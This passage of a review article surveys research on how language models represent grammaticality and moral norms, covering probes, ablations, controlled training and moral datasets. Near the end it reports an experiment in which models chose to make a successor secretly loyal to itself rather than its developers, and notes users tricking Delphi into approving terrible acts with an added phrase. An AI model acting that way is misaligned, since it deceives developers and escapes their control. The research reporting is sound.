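| SyntaxGym, mixed | 52% | 69% |

The figure for mixed sentences is again how often a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one (guessing gives 50%). The probe also did better than probability in the other five models, although its advantage within pairs was only about one percentage point for OLMo-3-7B.

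These results weaken Leivada's objection that models can tell good sentences from bad only by comparing them. The probe scores each sentence on its own, and its scores separate good sentences from bad much better than probabilities do, though the two groups' scores still overlap a good deal. Probability did better than the probe in all six models on pairs about ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words that the listener can supply. But on quantifiers, which had been difficult for GPT-2, the probe raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 62% to 84%.

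Damaged sentences are usually nonsense as well as ungrammatical, so the probe might have learned to detect nonsense instead of bad grammar. Wang and colleagues checked this with pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe was substantially worse than string probability at picking the more plausible sentence, which is reassuring because a probe for grammar should not separate two grammatical sentences. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with string probability (0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP), and adding the probability as an input did not consistently improve them.

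The probe also worked in languages it was not trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on English scored 83% on mixed Swedish sentences, compared with 66% for probability. The figures were 70% and 56% in Italian, 65% and 47% in Russian, and 70% and 59% in Japanese. An English probe contains no information about Japanese grammar, so the model itself must represent errors in the two languages in a somewhat similar way. The probe's advantage was smaller in small models, and probes trained on other languages transferred less well. In Dutch, probability remained better for comparing sentences within pairs.

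### A single direction for grammatical errors

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) uses an even simpler probe on 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Li and Kim subtracted the average activations for ungrammatical sentences from those for grammatical ones, using linguists' examples from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook. They tested this direction on the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP, judging one sentence at a time. They counted a set as a success if the direction was at least 5 percentage points more accurate than one made from randomly shuffled labels.

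The direction succeeded on 13% of the sets in the smallest model and on 94% in Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy was modest, averaging about 67% in English across the five models with the best results.

Li and Kim were more thorough than Wang and colleagues in ruling out other explanations. To test whether the direction tracked probability, they made a new direction from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If it tracked probability, it should have given the wrong answers, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. They also tested the direction on implausible sentences, both grammatical and ungrammatical, and accuracy fell by an average of only 1.1 points.

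A direction made from one kind of grammatical error worked for quite different kinds in 56% of tests, averaged across the models. When Li and Kim tried the grammatical directions on other properties, such as whether a sentence is true, plausible or easy to picture, only 11% of tests succeeded, so the overlap was small. The signal appeared as soon as a sentence went wrong. In "These dogs likes to jump", the researchers could detect the error at "likes" but not at "dogs".

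Within pairs, the direction scored up to 13 points lower than probability in small models but up to 7 points higher in large ones. Wang and colleagues found that probes beat probability even in models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, probably because they chose the best layer for each probe while Li and Kim always used the last layer. Li and Kim also found that Llama's direction for English worked nearly as well in other languages as directions made from those languages, but that Qwen3-4B's did much worse. Models evidently differ in how far they share a representation of grammar across languages.

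Neither team removed the direction from a model to see whether its writing became ungrammatical. That experiment might explain why models so rarely write ungrammatical sentences, a fact that puzzled Hu and colleagues. A model may use something like this direction when it writes, or it may only record an error after reading one.

### The first "moral direction"

Several years earlier, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) found a direction for morality in the model BERT, reported in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They gave BERT questions such as "Should I lie?", built from a selection of good, neutral and bad actions. The direction along which BERT's representations of these questions varied most accounted for about 26% of the variation, and they used it to score other phrases from −1 to 1.

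The scores correlated with people's yes-or-no answers at 0.78 in a group of 29 students and 0.79 in an online group of 234. The scores depended on more than the verb, since "killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" −1.0. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, almost as low as "eating humans" at −0.7. The students were evenly divided about eating meat, and the online group mostly approved of it. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1.

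When Schramowski and colleagues started from random verbs instead, the resulting scores correlated at best moderately with people's answers. Any such direction depends on a good choice of examples. Unlike greeting and loving, killing and stealing are immoral, dangerous, illegal and unpleasant to think about, so a correlation of 0.79 with people's answers can't show which of these the direction measures. To find out, researchers need sentences in which moral goodness varies while other kinds of goodness stay the same.

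### Wicked deeds and bad grammar

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, varied morality and grammar independently. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from very good to very bad, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. One group of native English speakers rated the grammar of the 68 sentences from −10 to 10, and another group rated the morality of the actions. People had no trouble separating the two:

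| Sentence | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | −7.45 | −9.20 |

Across all the sentences, people's ratings of grammar and morality were practically uncorrelated (0.05), but those of several open models were correlated, at 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. When asked only about grammar, Qwen2.5 7B rated "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 and an equally grammatical sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for poor villages at 9.29.

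The distortion ran in one direction. The models' moral ratings matched people's closely, at 0.91 or more, and were as independent of grammar as people's were. Their ratings of grammar were the ones that went wrong. This table shows how closely each model's grammar ratings correlated with the two sets of human ratings:

| Model | With people's grammar ratings | With people's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
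| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Because the two human ratings are almost uncorrelated, squaring these figures gives roughly the share of the variation in a model's grammar ratings that each human rating accounts for. For Gemma 3 27B, grammar accounts for about 64% of the variation and morality for 16%. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the shares are 92% and less than 1%. The closed models generally did not show the distortion, and neither did some open ones, such as Qwen3 32B. The number of parameters had almost no relation to the strength of the effect, but models from the same family tended to resemble each other.

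Wicked and ungrammatical sentences might both get low ratings only because they are unusual. To test this, Cho and colleagues chose versions of the sentences with similar perplexity at every level of error. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings still correlated at 0.40.

The researchers then derived two directions inside the open models, one from descriptions of good and bad deeds and another from pairs like "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store". In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the two directions correlated at 0.75. The researchers tested whether this overlap affected grammar ratings by changing the model's activations along the morality direction. Removing the direction had no reliable effect even on moral ratings, so they reversed the sign of the activations along it instead, which would turn (4, 7) into (−4, 7) in the earlier example. In the middle layers, this made Qwen2.5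 7B's grammar ratings more like people's. The same happened in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, though the size of the effect varied between layers. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the sizes of animals, did not change.

The ablation is the most persuasive part of the study because it improved the grammar ratings, and damaging a model rarely improves its performance. If the morality direction had been irrelevant to those ratings, disturbing it should have left them unchanged or made them worse. The ratings are less certain than they appear from the statistics, because the analysis treats the 68 sentences as independent when they describe only 17 actions, and a few oddly worded ones could have a large influence. The result for Gemma 3 27B is strong enough that it would probably survive a stricter test, but the result for Qwen2.5 7B in the same analysis was barely significant.

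Cho and colleagues ran a similar experiment with prices, in which the person donating a kidney notices the nurse's watch, which costs either $25 or $7,500. Even GPT-5.4 Nano's ratings of economic value correlated with the morality of the deed, at 0.46. But the prompt asked for the economic value of the sentence without mentioning the watch, and a kidney donation is arguably worth more than a watch. The researchers used shop prices as the correct answers and did not give people the same task, so people might have answered as the models did.

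### The same components for morals and manners

Grammar and morality are very different standards, and it is perhaps surprising that any model mixes them up. Etiquette is much closer to morality, so a model has more reason to handle the two together. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote minimal pairs for five standards, including prudence, which concerns a person's own interests:

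| Standard | Better | Worse | Rest of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting | Mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Etiquette | Greeting | Avoiding | the host on arrival at a party |
| Prudence | Inspecting | Forgetting | the tent before a first camping trip |
| Aesthetic | Trimming | Hacking | the hedges outside a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying | Trusting | a surprising statistic before citing it |

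Five people who did not know the study's purpose judged which standard each pair of phrases involved, and Liga and colleagues kept the pairs on which the five mostly agreed. Together with a set of purely descriptive pairs, such as good and bad harvests, this gave 227 pairs. The models read each phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". The researchers measured a model's verdict as the probability of 14 favourable next words, such as "right" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones.

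They concentrated on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Using an older set of moral pairs, they had picked out the ten heads in each model whose patching seemed most specific to moral verdicts. They then patched every head on the new pairs and calculated its share of the total effect:

share of a head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

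The ten heads chosen for their part in moral verdicts had at least as large a share on the other pairs, such as those about rude guests and badly trimmed hedges, as on the moral pairs. Averaged over the models, the ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the others was 1.00 when the phrase ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". If the heads were specifically moral, their share should have been larger on the moral pairs.

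Ablation results were consistent with this. When the prompt contained the word "morally", disabling the ten heads removed 23% of the preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about the other standards. On 400 everyday scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

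These heads may not be specific to norms. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about conduct. They seem to help determine whether something involving people is good or bad, whether or not anyone is to blame.

Hauser and colleagues had to look for a moral faculty in patients with brain damage, but researchers can disable a model's components on purpose and see which verdicts get worse. Liga and colleagues found part of the mechanism that produces verdicts in these 14 models, and that part is not specific to morality. Hauser thought that people do have a mechanism specific to morality. This result doesn't refute his view, since the models are not a product of evolution.

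### Models can still name the standard

The models could still usually identify which standard applied. When Liga and colleagues gave them a few examples and then a phrase ending in "is a matter of", each model completed it with the human judges' choice of standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five standards.

The models also distinguished morality from prudence when the wording was almost the same. For example, a driver who sets off without fastening their child's seatbelt endangers someone else, while one who forgets their own endangers only themselves. In 84% of such cases, the models assigned moral words a higher probability for the version that endangered someone else.

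This information had a small effect on verdicts. In the eight smaller models, Liga and colleagues removed or swapped the direction associated with moral words. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version by 2% to 11% on moral pairs, and by less or not at all on other pairs. By contrast, a direction made from acceptable and unacceptable conduct in the non-moral pairs shifted every kind of verdict in all 14 models. Adding that direction to make a model stricter about harm would probably also make it stricter about table manners.

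The study also shows that researchers can easily mistake a general component for a moral one. In an early comparison with neutral pairs, such as ones about the weather in Paris, 442 of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger effects on moral pairs. Most of that difference disappeared when the comparison pairs also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words. A similar problem affected features, which are patterns that a separate program learns to pick out from a model's activations. Most of the features that had seemed moral were responding to the word "morally". They were nearly as active when that word followed a phrase about a good harvest.

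The ten heads account for only part of each verdict. Other components could be more specialised, though Liga and colleagues found no such specialisation when they selected new heads from the new pairs. The original ten also mattered less consistently when the models chose between two options labelled A and B, where disabling them had more effect than disabling any of the random sets in only about half of the models. The instruction-tuned models received plain text to continue, not questions in a conversation, so the results may not describe how they behave as chatbots.

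Grammar was not among the standards. Nobody seems to have tested whether the ten heads also help the model judge whether sentences are grammatical, which would have been the most direct test of the comparison between grammar and conduct. Pairs such as "The key to the cabinets is rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are rusty" would not be hard to add, with each sentence in quotation marks and followed by "is grammatically". If disabling the heads also weakened these judgments, that would help explain the distortion that Cho and colleagues found.

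### Different kinds of moral concern

Moral foundations theory in psychology divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, while a rival theory reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They made a direction for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios and included breaches of social convention for comparison. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

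In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated posts about its own foundation from the comparison posts, but not by much. At the best layer, the two sets of scores were between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations apart, so many posts about loyalty, for instance, would score no higher than posts about something else. Steering had clearer effects. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a direction steadily raised the model's score for that foundation on a standard questionnaire. Steering with a few features usually worked at least as well.

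Yu and colleagues interpret this as support for the theory that morality has several distinct parts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports evidence against this theory. It measures how much the representations of different moral concepts share, and does the same for a matched set of non-moral concepts, including some about syntax and style. The shared part was about 20 times as large for the moral concepts. The study leaves open whether this shared part represents morality or just emotional charge, since descriptions of cruelty and betrayal are upsetting as well as morally relevant.

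Both findings can be true. Directions for loyalty and care may differ enough for a probe to tell them apart and still share a large component, just as north-east and north-west both point partly north. Neither finding conflicts with the shared heads, since Yu's directions mostly capture what kind of concern a text raises, while the heads help classify the conduct as good or bad. The findings do make it harder to use models as evidence about human psychology, because researchers can find either differences between foundations or a common core, depending on which they look for.

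### One sense of "good" or several

For conduct, the evidence best fits models that represent which standard applies but reach a verdict in largely the same way for each standard. Most of the models can tell good grammar, good manners and good deeds apart, at least when asked about one at a time, so they do not have a single sense of "good". Their senses of "good" also seem to overlap, because disabling attention heads chosen for moral verdicts weakens verdicts about manners and hedges more than it would if each sense were completely separate.

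Grammar fits this description less well. A model needs grammar to predict the next word, whether or not anyone asks for an evaluation, and the probe results suggest that it represents grammatical errors separately from most other things that make a sentence good or bad. But when asked for a rating from −10 to 10, the model has to turn this information into a score. It may then use the same general machinery it uses to rate conduct, and the sentence's content could influence the rating. That would explain why researchers can find a fairly pure signal of grammaticality in one model with a probe, while another model, asked for a rating, marks down a sentence about abandoned children.

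This explanation is a guess, and one result counts against it. Cho and colleagues also found the overlap between morality and grammar in base models, which have not been trained to give ratings. Their direction for grammar may also have captured more information unrelated to grammar than the one Wang and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of sentences. Applying Wang's probe to the sentences about the 17 actions would show whether the moral content affects the representation of grammar or only the rating.

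Tests that ask a model to rate grammar should include sentences about both good and bad deeds. If the ungrammatical sentences happened to describe worse events, the test would overstate how well some models judge grammar. Controlling for grammar in tests of moral judgment seems less necessary, since grammatical errors hardly affected the moral ratings.

The most capable models could be organised differently. Wang and colleagues examined no models above 9 billion parameters, Li and Kim none above 14 billion, Liga and colleagues also none above 14 billion, and Yu and colleagues none above 70 billion. Researchers outside the companies can't examine the activations of closed models. The closed models in Cho's experiment rated grammar without regard to morality. They may represent the two standards separately, or their representations may overlap and they may have learned to correct for this before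 answering. A learned correction might fail on an unfamiliar task in a way that separate representations would not. Cho and colleagues did find an overlap in embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, but these are different systems from the chatbots.

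## What models learn from text and from further training

Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but not how it learned to do it. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* reports that GPT-4 always preferred questions like "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" to "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?", and takes this as evidence that a learner can pick up such rules from text alone. But GPT-4 was trained on far more language than any child experiences, and its training text probably included linguistics articles about this contrast.

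Tests of moral judgment have the same problem. Researchers often take dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to disguise posts from the forum by rewriting them, and then to classify each rewritten post three times as likely to be from the forum or not. The model classified all but 7.2% of them as forum posts at least once. A model that can recognise the forum's style may also remember its verdicts, though this result doesn't show that it does.

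Controlled training avoids this problem. Researchers train two models in the same way on texts that differ in one respect, so any systematic difference between the models must come from the text. This applies the idea of a minimal pair to a whole training corpus. Linguists have used this method many times to study grammar, but hardly anyone has used it to study norms.

### The poverty of the stimulus

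According to Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children must have innate biases specific to language, because they settle on the correct grammatical rule even though the speech they hear fits several possible rules (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*).

Yes/no questions are the classic example. A child who hears "The man will leave" and "Will the man leave?" might conclude that questions are formed by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules work here, but they give different results for "The man who did read the book will leave". The first rule produces "Did the man who read the book will leave?" and the second produces "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Sentences that distinguish the rules made up less than 0.1% of speech to children in an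 earlier count and 0.22% in a count by Yang and colleagues. Yet most children use the second rule by about age five.

Yang and colleagues studied three other cases. The first is islands, such as the joined verb phrases that block a question. The second is reflexives. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" has to match "girl", not "boy". The third is "wanna", which can replace "want to" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?"

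### Training on as much language as a child hears

Estimates of how much language a child hears by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million words. Yang and colleagues built collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters transcribed speech, and another of 100 million. They stripped the three smaller collections of every sentence that directly illustrated the correct rules. For comparison, they also made versions with such sentences restored at their natural rate.

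They trained several kinds of model on these texts, including small transformers (the design behind today's chatbots) and simple models that predict each word from the previous four. The test had nine sets of 500 minimal pairs, and a model got a pair right if the grammatical sentence had the lower perplexity. These are the percentages correct, where guessing gives 50%:

| | Transformer, 10M words, examples removed | Transformer, 50M, examples removed | Transformer, 50M, examples kept | Transformer, 100M, examples kept | Four-word model, 50M, examples removed |
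|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 61.4 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 43.1 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 74.6 |

Keeping the direct examples made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all four rules from the amount of indirect evidence a child could plausibly hear.

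The results for islands and reflexives support this best. For yes/no questions, the transformers were barely above chance and did not improve with more text. A model that uses only the previous four words, and so can't track which clause it is in, did slightly better. It also got about three-quarters of the "wanna" pairs right, so a score well above 50% on those pairs does not show that a model has learned the rule.

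Children learn faster than the transformers. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children's accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six, and their accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 38% to 80% between about ages four and five. The comparison is loose because the children produced sentences or acted them out, while the models only had to prefer one sentence of a pair. Still, the transformers reached only 73.1% on reflexives after training on 100 million words. GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger of these transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached 95.1% on islands, 78.7% on yes/no questions and 77.5% on reflexives.

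The kind of text mattered as well as the amount. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia got 25.6% of the "wanna" pairs right, and GPT-2 got 43.6%, probably because the word rarely appears in encyclopedias and most other formal writing.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving small transformers a head start. Some were first trained on sequences of nested brackets, some had a built-in bias toward attending to words that are close in the sentence's structure, and some began with a short memory that gradually lengthened, as a child's does. These changes tended to improve scores on general grammar tests such as BLiMP, but none consistently helped with the four cases. If children do have an innate advantage, it is probably not as simple as any of these.

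### Learning a construction from its relatives

Other researchers remove a single construction from a larger body of text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls this method filtered corpus training. One filter removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "the key to the cabinets". Overall, the filters had little effect on the models' grammaticality judgments. A model trained without such subjects would still see "The key is rusty" and "She lost the key to the cabinets", and could presumably combine what it learned from each.

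Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained on a modest amount of text learned the construction even when the researchers had removed every example of it. Related constructions, such as "a few days", helped them learn it.

### What this shows about people

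Li and Kim summarise the dispute over what such results show about people. Wilcox and colleagues argue that if a model without built-in grammar learns a rule from text, the rule can be learned from data with little language-specific bias. Katzir, alone and with Fox, replies that the models have no real knowledge of grammar. Katzir showed that a chatbot can prefer a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

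Some experiments support the sceptics. Yang and colleagues cite work by Lan, Chemla and Katzir in which models failed to learn known exceptions to islands. They also cite a 2025 study in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed on two kinds of island under stricter scoring.

If a learner without innate grammar finds the correct rule, it is a counterexample to Chomsky's argument. The models trained on filtered text come close to providing one for islands and reflexives, but they do not show that children learn the same way. A model's failure would not prove that grammar is innate either, because children have other advantages. For instance, they can often see what people are talking about, although blind children learn language too.

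Mikhail's argument that children have an innate moral grammar has the same form, so a similar experiment could test it, though nobody seems to have run one. Researchers would train a model on as much language as a child hears, with the passages that distinguish means from side effects removed, and see whether it still judged Ned and Oscar differently.

### The missing experiment on moral text

No one seems to have trained a model on text without moral discussion and compared it with one trained on ordinary text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes the opposite, adding moral lessons written in the style of educational web pages. But the lessons were one part of a larger safety programme, so their own effect is hard to isolate.

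The nearest experiment concerns what people write about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model they removed documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the total. For two others they added invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions. In one case it had to design its own successor, and could make the new system loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

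| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents described situations like those in the article questions, so the results in the first column may partly reflect training on similar cases. None of the documents matched the textbook questions, but the good examples worked just as well on those. The advantage also remained after instruction tuning. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model that had seen examples of well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

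These results are weaker evidence about how models learn norms than they might seem. All four models were trained on much the same discussion of human lying, loyalty and betrayal, so they had similar opportunities to learn that deception is wrong. They differed in how their training text showed AI systems behaving. The added text may mainly have taught them what to expect of a character called an AI assistant.

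An experiment closer to the linguists' would remove everything about one norm, such as not jumping a queue, from the training text and test whether the model could infer the norm from passages about taking turns and sharing. Filtering would be harder than for grammar. A program can find nearly every subject that contains a prepositional phrase, but it could miss objections to queue-jumping that don't use the word "queue", such as a cough of disapproval in a novel.

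### Moral judgment during training

Researchers can also save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, and test each one. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a base model, from the first 36,000 steps of its training. The table shows when the probes' average accuracy first reached 70%, and how well a simple classifier could do from individual words alone:

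| What the probe distinguished | Example | Reached 70% at step | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral words | "She betrayed / greeted the woman" | 1,000 | 86% |
| Good and bad qualities | "excellent / terrible food" | 2,000 | 80% |
| Right and wrong in context | "She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother" | 5,000 | 63% |
| Good and bad grammar | "She handed the finished report / handed finished the report" | 6,000 | 59% |

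The probes succeeded earliest where single words gave the answer away. As Reblitz-Richardson warns, the order exactly follows the last column, so it doesn't show that the model learned morality before grammar.

A stricter test used four kinds of moral contrast, which depended on the motive, the person affected, the consequences or the roles involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of these and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. Accuracy rose from 55% at the start of training to about 82% by step 9,000 and then hardly changed. On the finished model it was 85%, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only words. So the model did learn to combine an act with its circumstances, and it did so early. By step 9,000 it had been trained on about 19 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of its eventual training but hundreds of times what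 a child hears by age five.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* followed the same checkpoints and found that the main relations between moral concepts such as care and loyalty formed within the first 5,000 steps and then changed slowly. Yu and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and concluded that later training rearranges this structure rather than creating it.

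### Conduct, reactions and rules

Text contains at least three kinds of evidence about norms. A writer may describe conduct ("He laughed during the eulogy"), report a reaction ("His aunt glared at him") or state a rule ("You shouldn't laugh at a funeral"). Grammar books state rules too, but they make up a tiny share of all text, so a model learns grammar mostly from use.

Models probably learn norms mostly from written reactions to conduct and from stated rules, because text only describes most conduct and leaves much of it out. This would fit the models' better results for behaviour that people consider vulgar.

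No training experiment has separated these kinds of evidence, but *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with models that were already trained. Each model controlled a newcomer in a simple simulated place, such as a café, where a hidden rule applied to everyone. The rules were arbitrary, such as a ban on using a certain door or a requirement that the queue zigzag, so that no model could know them from its training. (*Reading the Room* (2026) uses invented norms for the same reason.) A red X appeared on anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

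Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%. The models' guesses about the rule improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it must keep away from members of another group. Other characters then broke this supposed rule in 173 moves without punishment, but the model dropped it only after receiving a red X itself.

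According to Nichols, a child infers from the lack of complaints that walking past litter is allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make this kind of inference. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, training it further on a narrow set of examples. Its success on new rules of the same general kind rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other characters' behaviour.

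The experiment tested learning within a single episode, which may work differently from learning during training. A model that predicts text must somehow register what people usually do. But the results suggest that even capable models are much better at using a stated rule than a pattern of conduct.

Stated rules are not necessarily the best training text, though. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin. Probes for moral words reached 74% or 75% accuracy in all three models. When random noise was added to the activations, however, the probe failed sooner in the model trained on statements, at a noise level of 1.37 compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The difference between statements and stories was barely significant, and Darwin worked about as well as the stories,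 so the stories had no clear benefit either.

### Training on labelled judgments

Developers can also teach norms directly by training a model on situations that people have labelled. Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes et al., 2020) is a large collection of rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to laugh at others", written by paid online workers. Other workers rated each action from "very bad" to "very good".

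Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI combined this collection with several others into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million judgments, and used it to train a model called Delphi in 2021. People who checked the models' verdicts agreed with 92.1% of Delphi's and 52.3% of those from GPT-3 without special training. The researchers concluded that size alone does not give a model human values.

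Delphi was also a public website, and visitors soon found that it would approve of terrible acts if they added a phrase such as "if it makes everyone happy". In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues objected to automating moral judgment at all. They argued in part that the labels recorded what certain workers thought, while Delphi presented its answers as verdicts on what is right.

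Later work casts doubt on the conclusion about GPT-3. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had base models label examples from the Norm Bank and another collection without human help. Their method searches for the set of labels in which the model can best predict each label from the others. Training on these labels worked at least as well as training on human ones. The base models must therefore have learned most of the relevant distinctions from ordinary text, and GPT-3's poor score may have come from how researchers questioned it, as happened with grammar.

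If models learn the distinctions in pretraining, later training may be able to attach any verdict to them. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, tested this by reversing the norms in Moral Stories, the English collection on which Leteno's French one is based. For example, they changed "Not tipping your server is rude" to "You should not tip your server". They then trained seven models to decide whether an action was moral given a norm. The best one, ALBERT, was right 94.2% of the time with ordinary norms and 93.0% with reversed ones, and no model showed a larger gap. Models trained on the ordinary norms and tested on the reversed ones did worse than guessing, scoring 19% to 46%.

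Pretraining still mattered. Kiehne and colleagues trained models on ordinary, reversed and neutral norms together. Those with random starting weights learned only to give the most common answer, although longer training might have helped them. The pretrained ALBERT got about 90% of both the ordinary and the reversed cases right.

Each question included the norm, so a model could succeed by checking whether the action complied with it. A system built to check whether one sentence follows from another scored 78% and 77% on the two versions without any training on the actions. Kiehne's result therefore shows that models easily learn to apply unusual rules when the rules are stated, but it doesn't show that they give up their own.

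More recent datasets cover more societies. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) starts from 610 norms from 124 countries and regions and describes each in three situations: before anyone has acted, when somebody follows the norm, and when somebody breaks it. It aims to teach a model to distinguish what people did from what the norm requires, which ordinary text often leaves to the reader.

### How easily preferences change

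Mistral-7B's perplexities showed almost no preference for moral actions over immoral ones. Leteno and colleagues tried to create a preference in the base version of the model with direct preference optimisation, a common method of further training. The method uses pairs of texts, of which one is marked as better, and adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(a) ÷ P₀(a)) − log(P(b) ÷ P₀(b))])

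Here *a* is the preferred action and *b* is the other one. P is the probability the model now assigns to an action, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when training raises the probability of *a* relative to *b*. Swapping *a* and *b* trains the opposite preference.

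Leteno and colleagues trained separate copies of a language model to prefer either the moral or the immoral action, using 8, 84, 840 or 8,400 stories, and tested them on 3,500 others. With 84 stories, the preference visibly shifted. With 840, the model almost always gave lower perplexity to the action it had been trained to prefer, whether moral or immoral. The preference shifted slightly more easily in English than in French, and the model kept its other reasoning abilities.

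Leteno and colleagues conclude that the model's moral alignment is easy to influence, but the model had hardly any preference to overturn, and the training acts directly on the probabilities that the test measures. A more informative experiment would measure how many examples it takes to reverse Mistral's answers to direct questions, which strongly favoured the moral action.

Leteno and colleagues did not test whether grammatical preferences can be reversed with as few examples, so the question remains open. A researcher could run the same training on pairs from BLiMP with the ungrammatical sentence marked as better. In the earlier illustration, a correct sentence was 1,000 times as probable as the same sentence with a particular error. Training would have to cancel a difference of about 6.9 in log probability (the natural logarithm of 1,000) before the preference reversed, whereas for the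 moral stories the average difference was close to zero. If grammar did take more examples, the reason might be this larger initial difference and not that grammar is more deeply embedded in the model. Some errors might also be easy to teach, because a model that has seen northern English dialects already has a pattern for "The cats annoys Tim".

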